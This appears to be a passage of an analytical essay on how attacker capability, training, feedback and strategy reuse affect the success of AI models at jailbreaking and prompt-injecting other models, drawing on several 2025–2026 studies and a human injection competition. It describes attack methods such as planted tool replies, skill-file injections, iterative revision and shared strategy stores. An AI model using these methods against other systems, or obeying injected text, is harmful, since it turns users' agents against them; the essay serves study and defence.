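The fraction inside the brackets is the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On this scale, the step from 0.50 to 0.55 has a length of 0.20 and the step from 0.90 to 0.95 a length of 0.75. The gap is then

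gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

It is positive if the attacker is the more capable model and negative if the target is. The success rate also runs from 0 to 1, so it gets the same conversion, and the relation between the two is a straight line:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

The slope k determines how strongly the gap affects the success rate, and b sets the success rate when the two scores are equal. Each target has its own line, and the medians across targets are k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

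If the attacker and target have equal scores, the gap is 0 and logit(ASR) is −0.79, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 1 / (1 + e^0.79), or about 31%.

An attacker that scores 0.62 and a target that scores 0.80 have logits of 0.49 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.90. Multiplying by 1.73 gives −1.55, and adding −0.79 gives −2.34. The predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^2.34), or about 9%.

The formula is easier to grasp when written with odds:

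odds of success = 0.45 × (attacker's odds / target's odds)^1.73

Here the attacker has 1.63 right answers for every wrong one, and the target has 4. If the attacker's ratio of right to wrong answers doubles, its odds of success against the same target rise by a factor of 2^1.73, or about 3.3. The table gives estimates from the median line for a few more attacker-target pairs.

| Attacker's score | Target at 0.40 | Target at 0.62 | Target at 0.80 | Target at 0.90 |
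|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 31% | 9% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 0.62 | 68% | 31% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 91% | 68% | 31% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 98% | 90% | 65% | 31% |

Reading down a column shows how the same target fares as attackers improve. A target scoring 0.80 resists 91% of requests from an attacker scoring 0.62, but only 35% from one scoring 0.90. Panfilov and colleagues therefore warn that better open-weight models increase the risk to systems already in use.

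The table also shows that the curve and the straight-line trend differ slightly. Averaged over these four targets, success rises by about 0.8 percentage points per point of MMLU-Pro between attackers scoring 0.40 and 0.62, but by about 1.25 between 0.62 and 0.80. A straight line may fit the averages well within the range of models tested, but the curve and the line would give different forecasts for attackers beyond that range.

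All of these rates assume 25 attempts. If attempts were independent, the attacker that succeeds 9% of the time within 25 attempts would need about 100 to reach 31%. The real number is probably higher because some requests are much harder than others. Still, a weaker attacker can make up some of the difference by trying more times, and the formula doesn't account for the number of attempts.

### How far to trust the 31%

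The study's appendix lists the fitted line for each target, and b is positive for 19 of the 23 targets that are not outliers. Their median therefore can't be −0.79, which casts doubt on that figure. A positive b means a success rate above 50% at equal scores.

The list is unchanged from the first version of the study, which had two attack methods, but the median values come from the revised version, which had four. That may explain the mismatch, depending on how the researchers combined the methods. If they averaged the methods, adding two weaker ones would lower the rate. But if they used the best method's rate for each pair, adding methods cannot lower it, and the fall in b would need another explanation.

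The choice of b greatly changes the absolute figures. If b were +0.5, a value picked only for illustration, an attacker would break an equally capable target on 62% of requests instead of 31%, and the attacker at 0.62 would break the target at 0.80 on 26% instead of 9%. The trend has the same direction in both cases, but the 31% figure depends on using the published median.

It also affects how to read the study's summary that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. The fitted curve has no break at that point. In percentage points, it is steepest where success is 50%. With the median values, the attacker is still ahead there, for instance at 0.86 against a target at 0.80. If b is positive, however, the steepest part is where the target is ahead.

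### Are capable targets safer because they are capable?

The formula uses a model's MMLU-Pro score as a proxy for its skill when it is the attacker and for its resistance when it is the target. The case for using the score for resistance is weaker.

Panfilov and colleagues fit a separate line for each target, so the target's score is constant along a line and only the attackers differ. The slope k therefore measures how much an attacker gains from being more capable. The additional safety training that newer targets have had should not distort k, because a target's safety training is the same for every attacker and ends up in b. But safety training and capability are mixed together when one target is compared with another, so the lines are little help in determining whether a target becomes harder to break as it becomes more capable.

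Four early Llama models resisted attack far better than their exam scores predict, and Panfilov and colleagues treat them as outliers. Heavy safety training by Meta, their developer, probably explains this. If enough safety training can make a weak model hard to break, then some of the resistance of stronger and newer models may also come from safety training rather than from their capability.

The study's own attackers are further evidence that a high exam score doesn't protect a model that has lost its training to refuse. Many of these models would have refused harmful requests before the researchers retrained them. Afterwards they complied, although their general knowledge was presumably much the same.

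Outside evidence supports this reading. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues (2025) attacked models of different sizes on several classification tasks. Larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. In adversarial training, they needed fewer examples to learn to withstand an attack but more computing power. The attack success rate also rose smoothly as the attacker used more computing power, whether or not the target had been adversarially trained.

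An older experiment by Ganguli and colleagues (2022) had people attack chat models of three sizes. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to break, while the other kinds showed no clear trend with size. Howe and colleagues point out that three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern agrees with their own results. Capability seems to help a model get more out of its safety training, but it probably doesn't replace that training.

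Some weaker attackers may still succeed against a more capable target. Researchers trained a program to beat a superhuman Go program by exploiting its blind spots, even though human amateurs could beat the attacking program. That attacker had trained at length against its victim, unlike the models in the jailbreak study. The capability gap describes what general-purpose models achieve with standard methods, and a specialised attacker may do much better than its general ability suggests.

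### What the curve predicts for human attackers

Most developers rely partly on people to find jailbreaks before a model is released. Human ability stays roughly constant while models improve, so Panfilov and colleagues use the curve to forecast how well these people will do. They give the human attacker an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, which matches a well-known estimate of expert performance (89.8%) on MMLU, the easier exam that MMLU-Pro was developed from.

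Based on the median line, a human attacker scoring 0.898 would break a target scoring 0.80 on 64% of requests, a target scoring 0.85 on 49%, one scoring 0.90 on 30%, and one scoring 0.95 on 11%. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that attackers of fixed ability, including people, may become ineffective against future models.

No people took part in the experiment, so the forecast depends on the score assumed for the human attacker. An expert-level score across all subjects describes a panel of specialists better than any one person, and a gifted jailbreaker may know little about chemistry or law. If the human attacker's score is 0.70 instead of 0.898, the forecast against a target at 0.90 drops from 30% to 4%. But an academic exam probably doesn't measure what makes people good at jailbreaking, so someone who scores 0.70 could still be good at it.

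Scores near 100% are also a problem, because small differences in score there become large differences in logits. Two extra percentage points move a target three times as far in logits at 90% as at 60%, so a few questions with wrong answer keys could noticeably change the forecast for the most capable models.

People are also not limited to 25 attempts or to a published method. They can work on one target for weeks and share what they find. They can also use a language model themselves, so their ability is no longer fixed. The forecast is most believable when a company hires people to test each new model by hand for a set number of hours and compares the results from year to year. A falling success rate in those tests could mean that the models have become safer, but the curve predicts the same fall if the models have only become more capable relative to their testers.

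## Does the pattern hold for the frontier models of 2026?

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the pattern holds for prompt injection, using four Gemini models as attackers and seven models of 2026 as targets. The most capable attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, had the highest success rate against every target. But the three weaker attackers hardly differed, so the study is weaker evidence of a steady trend than the jailbreak experiments. A target's resistance seems to depend at least as much on its training as on its capability.

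### A hundred scenarios and sixteen agents

The researchers used Gemini to invent 249 tools in 53 areas, from flight booking to thermostats, and to build 100 scenarios from them. In each scenario, an agent works on a user's request with tools from one area, and the attacker tries to make it take a specific action in an unrelated area. The tutoring session that ends with blood-pressure readings is one of these scenarios.

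The goals are deliberately harmless, so that a model can't pass the test just by refusing actions that look dangerous. Kurakin and colleagues add that harmless actions can combine into harmful ones. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to ransomware. The results don't show how often the same attackers would have achieved an openly harmful goal, though that rate would probably be lower.

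On each attempt in the search, an agent proposes a text, a program places it in a tool's reply and lets the target respond, and a rule scores the response from 0 to 1. Calling the intended tool earns 0.4, and the rest depends on the details. In the blood-pressure scenario, a target that enters both pressures correctly but gets the heart rate wrong scores 0.82. Only a score above 0.99 counts as a success, but the agents use the lower scores to judge whether they are getting closer. The 16 agents share what they find and try again, up to 320 times per scenario. Most of the published figures cover only the first 150 attempts.

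These conditions favour the attacker. Someone who plants text in a stranger's mailbox usually can't see how the agent responded or get a score for the attempt. The researchers also switched off the defences outside the Gemini models. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes such defences in its product: filters that scan web pages and emails before the model acts on them, rules about which links it may open, and a separate agent that asks the user to confirm high-impact actions.

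In one smaller test, the researchers left the defences on. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios with 25 queries each, and succeeded in 6. An existing automated attack from the Prompt Siren toolkit succeeded in 2, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Without the defences and with 150 queries, GLM-5.3 succeeded against the same model in about 89% of the study's own scenarios. The two tests also differ in their goals and query budgets, so it isn't clear how much of the gap the defences explain.

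### One large step

The table gives attack resistance rates in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attacker. The last column uses the full budget of 320 queries, and the others use 150.

| Target | 3.6 Flash attacking | 3.7 Flash attacking | 3.8 Flash attacking | Argon attacking | Argon attacking, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
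| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 42.1 | 42.1 | 38.7 | 23.1 | 12.3 |

Mean resistance at 150 queries falls by 19 points from the weakest attacker to the strongest, and 15.6 of those points come in the last step. This is consistent with a capability trend, because the steps in capability probably weren't equal either. The first three attackers are successive versions of Google's Flash line, while Argon is its new frontier model. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi calls it clearly much stronger than 3.8 Flash. But Kurakin and colleagues only rank their attackers by capability and give no general capability scores, so the results can't show the shape of the trend.

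With 100 scenarios, sampling error is considerable. The 95% margin on a rate p is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100), or about 9 points at 70% and 10 at 50%. The margin on the difference between two such rates is about 13 points. When Argon replaced 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Gemini 3.7 Flash's resistance fell by 39 points, three times that margin. Among the three weaker attackers, the largest difference against any one target is 12 points, about what chance could produce. Averaging over seven targets reduces the margin to roughly 3 points if the errors are independent, so the 3.4-point difference between 3.7 and 3.8 Flash as attackers is borderline.

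The study reports two of these pairings twice, with different results but apparently the same settings. With 3.8 Flash attacking, 3.6 Flash resists 17.0% of attacks the second time instead of 11.0%, and Argon resists 99.1% instead of 100%. The six-point difference is within sampling error. But 99.1% is impossible with exactly 100 scenarios and one run each, so the researchers must have counted something differently the second time.

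Most of the targets are of little use for comparing the attackers, because attacks on them nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Over 70% of Argon's lead over 3.8 Flash comes from the two targets with intermediate success rates, Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash itself. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, Argon succeeded 69% of the time and 3.8 Flash 30%. Against 3.8 Flash, the rates were 66% and 27%. In both cases Argon's odds of success were roughly five times as high, which is the increase the gap formula for jailbreaks would predict if an attacker's exam score rose from 80% to about 91%.

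Part of Argon's lead could come from differences in how often the models refused. Panfilov and colleagues retrained their attackers not to refuse, while Kurakin and colleagues describe only the removal of safety classifiers. But a model has little reason to refuse a harmless goal, so the effect is probably small.

The capability gap alone does not decide the outcome, because success rates varied widely even when models attacked themselves and the gap was zero. Within 150 queries, Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded against itself in 83% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 18%, 3.8 Flash in 27% and Argon in 13%. 3.6 and 3.7 Flash were equally strong attackers, with the same mean to one decimal place, but 3.7 Flash was much harder to attack. Google presumably trained it to resist injections.

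Training probably also explains why the three open-weight models resisted only 1 to 5% of Argon's attacks within 150 queries, even though Kurakin and colleagues report high scores for them on standard capability tests.

### More queries, and a memory

Argon resisted its own attacks in 87% of scenarios over 150 queries and in 66% over 320. If each query had the same chance of success, the rate at 320 queries would have been 0.87^(320/150), or 74%. The same calculation predicts 10% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which matches the study's result, and 8% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, for which the study found 6%.

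Although the easiest scenarios break first, the success rate per query did not fall as the search went on, perhaps because the agents were learning from earlier attempts. The 66% therefore depends on when the researchers stopped, and a larger budget would probably have lowered it.

The attackers also did better when they could read the target's reasoning, which the main experiments hid from them. When 3.8 Flash attacked with the reasoning visible, resistance fell from 73% to 61% for a 3.8 Flash target and from 100% to 92% for Argon.

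Giving the attackers a record of what had worked had a much larger effect. The software keeps a store of strategies, each with a short description and examples of successful texts, and gives each team one strategy to start from. For the main results, the researchers filled this store during earlier runs on an older Gemini model and then froze it.

They also tried starting with an empty store. In one version it stayed empty. In the other, a language model compared each successful text with the stored strategies and, if none matched, wrote a new entry that the agents could use in later scenarios. The table shows how often Gemini 3.8 Flash, the target in all these runs, resisted within 150 queries.

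| Attacker | Store stays empty | Store filled beforehand and frozen | Store starts empty and grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 34% | 5% |

A growing store lowered resistance to both attackers by 30 points compared with an empty one. An approach that works in one scenario evidently works in many others, so the attacker only has to discover it once. But this means the 100 scenarios are no longer separate trials, because a lucky find early in the run can carry over to dozens of later ones. A second run might come out quite differently from 5%, and the usual margin of error doesn't account for this.

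The pre-filled strategy store helped 3.8 Flash by 18 points and Argon by one. Without it, the two attackers are 56 points apart instead of 39, so the main table probably understates the advantage of a more capable attacker. The store may also explain why the three Flash models have such similar results in that table, since all of them could use the same ready-made strategies. Running the two older Flash models with an empty store would test this, but the study doesn't report such results.

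### Does skill at hacking predict skill at injection?

Kurakin and colleagues read the attackers' logs to see what Argon did differently. Its agents checked the shared table of results more often, converged on a promising approach sooner, and were better at making the planted text fit the user's task. The researchers think models that are better at other cybersecurity tasks also tend to be better injection attackers. They compare five attackers' results with those models' scores on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model finds software flaws and shows that they can be exploited.

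| Attacker | ExploitBench score | Resistance of Gemini 3.6 Flash | Resistance of Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.3% | 17.0% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24.7% | 15.0% | 100.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 9.0% | 96.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 3.0% | 87.0% |

The rank correlation between ExploitBench score and resistance is −0.9 for the first target and −0.8 for the second. Five models can be ranked in only 120 ways, so even correlations this strong could arise by chance. A random order would produce a negative correlation at least as strong 4% of the time for the first target and 7% for the second.

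The result also depends heavily on Argon. Among the other four models, GLM-5.3 has by far the best ExploitBench score but was no better an attacker than Kimi K3, and the spread from 9% to 17% is within sampling error.

As with persuasion, even a firm correlation could simply reflect general ability. Kurakin and colleagues leave further analysis of the link to future work.

ExploitBench scores don't predict how well a model resists attacks. GLM-5.3 scores more than twice as high as Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it withstood Argon's attacks in 1% of scenarios, while Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood them in 34%.

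### Are human attackers fading?

If the capability-gap curve holds, people will succeed less often against newer models. Kurakin and colleagues write that human prompt injection attacks may indeed be nearing saturation, the point at which they hardly ever work on the newest models. The evidence comes from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

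In a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and then replied to its user without revealing it. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they wanted the agent to take, which real attackers often wouldn't.

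The participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of weaknesses to exploit. Even against Opus 4.5, they succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues also checked whether more capable models were harder to break. The correlation between attack success rate and a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, was −0.31. With 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so capability might protect a model considerably or not at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models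 resisted attacks better, but the researchers think a model's family and training matter more than its capability. These results weaken the forecast about human attackers, which relies on the target's exam score.

The claim that human attacks are nearly exhausted is based on replaying past attacks. After the competition, the organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on the same models and two others. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because they included some that had originally beaten it, and 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues report that the rate is now below 1% for recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports a rate of 0.7% for Argon in Google's tests, probably from the same kind of replay.

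A replay can't show how well people would do if they attacked the new model directly. Participants wrote these texts for older models, and the organisers gave developers the attacks on their own models, so some newer versions may have been trained on them. The collection also consists largely of attacks on weak targets, with only 44 of the 2,679 coming from Opus 4.5, the hardest target. The Opus 4.5 attacks worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Most attacks in such a collection would fail against a robust model, even if skilled people could still break that model.

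*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) found something similar with new texts. Saban wrote injections by hand from descriptions in published papers and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as the models carried out tasks in a web browser. None of the 140 attempts succeeded, which puts the true success rate below about 2.6%. These texts were fixed too, whereas the competitors could revise theirs after seeing how the models responded.

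Argon's 0.7% and the 34% of scenarios in which its own attacks succeeded against it don't show that machines have overtaken people, because the 34% allows 320 queries per scenario, whereas a replay normally uses each text once. Per query, Argon succeeded against itself roughly once in 700 to 900 tries, a lower rate than people had against Opus 4.5. The scenarios and targets differ, so this doesn't show that people are better either. A direct comparison would require people and machines to attack the same new model with the same number of tries. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the competition with the latest models, which would at least test whether human success is falling.

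### From one generation to the next

Developers often test a new model alongside its predecessor and publish the results in a system card, the safety report released with the model. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes such results for Claude Opus 5, and Saban quotes a pair of figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Townsend, in SecurityWeek, and Willison, on his blog, report older comparisons. The table includes figures from all four sources, with Willison's prevention scores converted to success rates.

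| Older and newer model | Test | Success against older | Success against newer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0, Gemini 2.5 | Automated attack in an email scenario | 99.8% | 53.6% | Townsend |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 26% | 29% | Willison |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Web browsing, repeated attempts | 49.36% | 1.29% | Saban |
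| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 | Up to 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% | Schneier |

The tests differ, so only the two rates within a row are comparable. Three of the four rows show a clear improvement. In the fourth, Opus 4 did slightly worse than the older Sonnet 3.7, but with Anthropic's safeguards on, Opus 4 prevented 89% of attacks and Sonnet 3.7 prevented 88%.

These figures show that newer models usually resist attacks better, but not that greater capability is the reason. Developers train their models against injections between releases, and some do more of this training than others. In the same test as Opus 5, the most robust model from any other developer was Meta's Muse Spark, which attackers broke 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. The gap between Muse Spark and Opus 5 is wider than the gap between the two generations of Opus.

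Developers also choose which comparisons to publish. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by thezvi, reports that Argon significantly outperformed 3.8 Flash on all its prompt-injection tests, which agrees with Kurakin and colleagues' measurements. But thezvi complains that elsewhere the report switches its baseline between 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always comes out ahead.

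The best evidence that capability isn't enough comes from testing the same model in different settings. Besides the browser tests, Saban reports attacks on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as coding agents, using hand-written injections in skill files, which an agent loads to learn how to do a certain kind of job. The most successful method worked on Sonnet 4.6 in 40 of 40 attempts and on GPT-5.4 in 79 of 100. Averaged over all methods, the success rates were 33.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% for GPT-5.4.

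Some of the difference may come from the format, because an agent is supposed to follow a skill file but not orders from a web page. Saban's explanation is that developers have concentrated their safety training on browsing, where attacks have received the most attention. General capability can't explain the difference, because the same model, with identical weights, resisted in the browser and gave way in the coding tests.

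## What besides general capability makes a model a strong attacker?

Models of similar standing can differ greatly as attackers. In a jailbreak experiment published in February 2026, DeepSeek-R1 got answers with the most harmful grade for 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so for only 12.86%, although both were leading open-weight models in 2025. If the capability-gap formula applied here, a difference that large would require one model to score 50% on MMLU-Pro and the other more than 91%. Behaviour is a likelier explanation, because Qwen3 often revealed its plan or confused its role with the target's. Feedback from the target and training as an attacker can also make a large difference.

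### Four attackers with the same instructions

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) used four reasoning models as attackers. A reasoning model is an LLM that works through a problem in private notes before it answers. Each attacker received a set of instructions and 70 harmful goals, and pursued each goal in a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models. Three LLM judges scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 meaning detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

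The intervals in the table come from the preprint *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025). The last column shows how often the targets refused.

| Attacker | Goals with a top-scoring reply | 95% interval | Average harm score | Refusals by targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.00% | 81–95% | 1.845 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% | 77–93% | 2.192 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | 60–81% | 1.704 | 801 |
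| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% | 7–23% | 0.550 | 2,003 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini are too close to rank, but Qwen3 is clearly the weakest. Despite instructions to hide its strategy, it often explained the strategy to the target or listed the questions it was about to ask, which revealed the attack in advance. It also confused its role with the target's and began trying to prevent the jailbreak, which moved the conversation to safe topics. Each attacker sent 6,300 messages, and the targets refused 32% of Qwen3's, compared with 13 to 20% of the others'.

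The other three attackers differed mainly in what they did after a jailbreak succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 often recognised the jailbreak, cited ethical concerns and withdrew. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and stop asking. Grok 3 Mini asked for more detail, which is why it has the highest average score even though DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on slightly more goals.

This kind of persistence can't explain the gap between 90% and 12.86%, because a goal counts as achieved after a single top-scoring reply. It may explain part of Gemini's lower rate, since Hagendorff and colleagues report that Gemini's early withdrawal typically kept its scores below the maximum.

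Panfilov and colleagues reduced this source of variation by retraining all their attackers not to refuse. Hagendorff's team used the models as released, so their ranking reflects both skill at attacking and tendency to refuse. That combined measure matters to someone who uses a public model to attack, but it is less useful for finding out whether capability makes an attacker stronger.

### Where the 97% comes from

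This experiment's headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 goals. The researchers counted a goal as achieved if any attacker got a top-scoring reply from any target. With four attackers, nine targets and ten turns, there were 360 chances to achieve each goal.

Single turns rarely succeeded. The share of replies with the top score ranged from 2.31% for goals about drugs to 7.89% for goals about cybercrime. Even at 2.31%, one would expect about eight top-scoring replies among 360, so unsurprisingly, nearly every goal had at least one.

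The rates in the table are totals of the same kind, since each attacker had 90 chances per goal across nine targets. Success varied as much by target as by attacker. The four attackers together got a top-scoring reply from DeepSeek-V3 on 63 goals, from GPT-4o on 43 and from Claude 4 Sonnet on 2. A single attacker used against a single target could therefore succeed almost never or very often, depending on the pair.

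The attackers did have some effect, though. When the targets received the 70 requests directly, even the most compliant one, DeepSeek-V3, gave a top-scoring answer to only 4.28% of them.

### Reasoning helps, and so do good instructions

The same team also tested DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before it answers, as an attacker. They gave it the same instructions and a random subset of the goals, and only 4 of the targets' 900 replies received the top score. The average harm score was 0.885, less than half of DeepSeek-R1's on the full set. They conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for high success rates.

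This comparison is fairly good because DeepSeek developed R1 from the same base model as V3, and the main difference is R1's reasoning training. But Qwen3 235B is also a reasoning model, and its average score of 0.550 was lower than V3's, so reasoning evidently doesn't help an attacker that strays from its task.

Some of the success is also due to the people who wrote the attacker's instructions and refined them through extensive pretesting. When they replaced these instructions with a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacker did not appear able to succeed. If they did most of the pretesting with one or two of the models, the final instructions may suit those models best and put the others at a disadvantage unrelated to ability. Allowing more than ten turns did not raise the success rate.

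The paper's abstract describes jailbreaking as now accessible to non-experts. That seems true only for non-experts who have instructions someone else has written and tested.

### A small model that beat a large one

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) also reports a result that doesn't fit a ranking by capability. Eight attackers tried to make a model give an unfaithful answer, meaning one that the text in front of it doesn't support. Each attacker read 500 short passages from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset, and wrote three questions about each passage, one of which was supposed to contain a false premise. For a passage about the Normans, for instance, the false premise might be that they came from southern France.

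Two Llama models answered the questions, and three LLM judges voted on whether each answer was faithful to the passage. Every percentage in the table is based on 1,500 questions.

| Attacker | Success against Llama-3.1-8B | Success against Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.27% | 13.00% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 7.47% | 6.67% |
| Qwen2-72B | 6.67% | 7.33% |
| C4ai-command-r | 5.60% | 5.40% |
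| Qwen2-7B | 4.93% | 4.33% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.20% | 2.93% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.53% | 2.20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.47% | 1.67% |

Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters, was the strongest attacker against both targets. Llama-3.1-70B, many times its size, succeeded less than half as often against the smaller target and less than a quarter as often against the larger one, and these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

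Within the Llama and Qwen2 families, the larger model still did better than the smaller one against both targets. The order was reversed only in the Phi family. One result from the study's Arabic experiments also suggests that capability helps. Claude 3.5, one of the strongest models among the attackers there, succeeded 24% of the time against the Arabic model ALLaM, while the average success rate against ALLaM on news texts was 12.71%.

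The task has little in common with jailbreaking or prompt injection. The attacker wrote its questions without learning how the target answered, so it couldn't adapt or persist. It also didn't have to overcome any refusal training. Alotaibi and colleagues warn against comparing their rates with jailbreak rates.

A weak attacker might even have an advantage. If Phi-3.5-mini misread a passage, it could accidentally write a question with a false premise, and a confused answer from the target would count as a success. This is speculation, but it would explain why such a small model came first. The Llama attackers may have been at a disadvantage because both targets were also Llama models, which may be good at answering the sort of question other Llama models write.

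The measurement is also unreliable. Compared with GPT-4o's verdicts, the three-judge vote had an F1 score of 0.325, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For every answer that both the vote and GPT-4o called unfaithful, there were about four on which they disagreed. Individual judges differed even more, rating anywhere from 0.20% to 15.88% of the smaller target's answers as unfaithful.

The study is therefore weak evidence about jailbreaks, but it does suggest that an attacker's success rate can be high for reasons other than skill.

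### What feedback adds

Most attackers in other experiments can see how the target responded and try again. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) tested how much this helps. The attacker was an internal OpenAI model that had not been trained to refuse. Its task was to write a message that made the target break an instruction from its developer.

The attacker could use its queries to try separate attacks, each written from scratch, or to test a draft on the target, read the result and revise. More queries raised the success rate either way. For the same number of queries, revising worked better, and its advantage was largest when the attacker had many queries.

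The lead would grow with more attempts. Suppose a fresh attack works 5% of the time. Ten independent attacks then have a 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, chance of at least one success. If the attacker instead learns enough from each failure to raise its next chance by one percentage point, reaching 14% on the tenth attempt, the chance of at least one success rises to about 63%. After only two attempts, the chances would be 9.8% without learning and 10.7% with it, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

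The attacker in this experiment got much more feedback than an outsider attacking a deployed system normally would. Its tool returned the target's whole response, the target's probability of producing each word, and comments from LLM judges.

An attacker can also carry lessons from one case to the next, as in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, where it kept a growing store of strategies. It also needs some ability to use feedback, which Mixtral failed to do when it just copied the layout of its score report.

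### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained specifically to attack other models, mainly with prompt injections. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a reward based on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. OpenAI trained the attacker and its targets, called defenders, at the same time, which is known as self-play.

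Most of the practice scenarios came from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its agents. A user might ask an agent to make slides, for example, and the attacker might be allowed to alter one of the market reports that the agent has downloaded. Each round went as follows:

1. The training program picks a scenario and one of the defenders.
2. It picks the place where the attacker may write, usually a tool's reply, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the agent to delete a folder.
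3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final text. The program discards the test conversations.
4. Fixed rules and LLM judges check that the text is something an outsider could really have planted. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the text, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. The program works out the rewards and updates both models.

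The attacker earns its reward if the submitted text is valid and achieves the goal. The defender earns its reward if it ignores the attack and completes the user's task. Without the task requirement, the defender could earn its reward by doing nothing. The two rewards are not exact opposites, because neither model earns a reward when the attack fails and the defender also fails to complete the task.

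The validity check in step 4 serves a similar purpose for the attacker. Without it, the attacker could learn to win by changing things no real attacker controls, such as the format of the search tool.

In smaller trial runs, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. The researchers also tested later versions of the attacker against earlier versions of the defender. The attacker improved almost steadily against all of them, so it had kept its old skills while adapting to the newest defender.

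With only one defender, however, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Similarly, an attacker trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and worse against others.

Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, especially ones that were robust to different kinds of attack. No single kind of text works on all of them, so the attacker has to learn what each one is vulnerable to. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests the attacker had learned to adapt its text to each defender.

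The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI says no published safety training run of this kind has been larger.

### GPT-5.5, GPT-Red and people

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues organised. It removed the participants' attacks and had its own models write new ones against GPT-5.1. Neither the scenarios nor the goals had appeared in GPT-Red's training.

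When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the target, it did about as well as the human participants. With access to the target, it did significantly better. GPT-Red had the same access and did better still. It succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human participants in 13%, according to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the model.

This is strong evidence that training matters, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red began as the same model. Their general capability was presumably about equal, since the developers mixed ordinary tasks into the training to preserve it. But some of the difference between 13% and 84% comes from access to the target rather than training, since access had already helped GPT-5.5.

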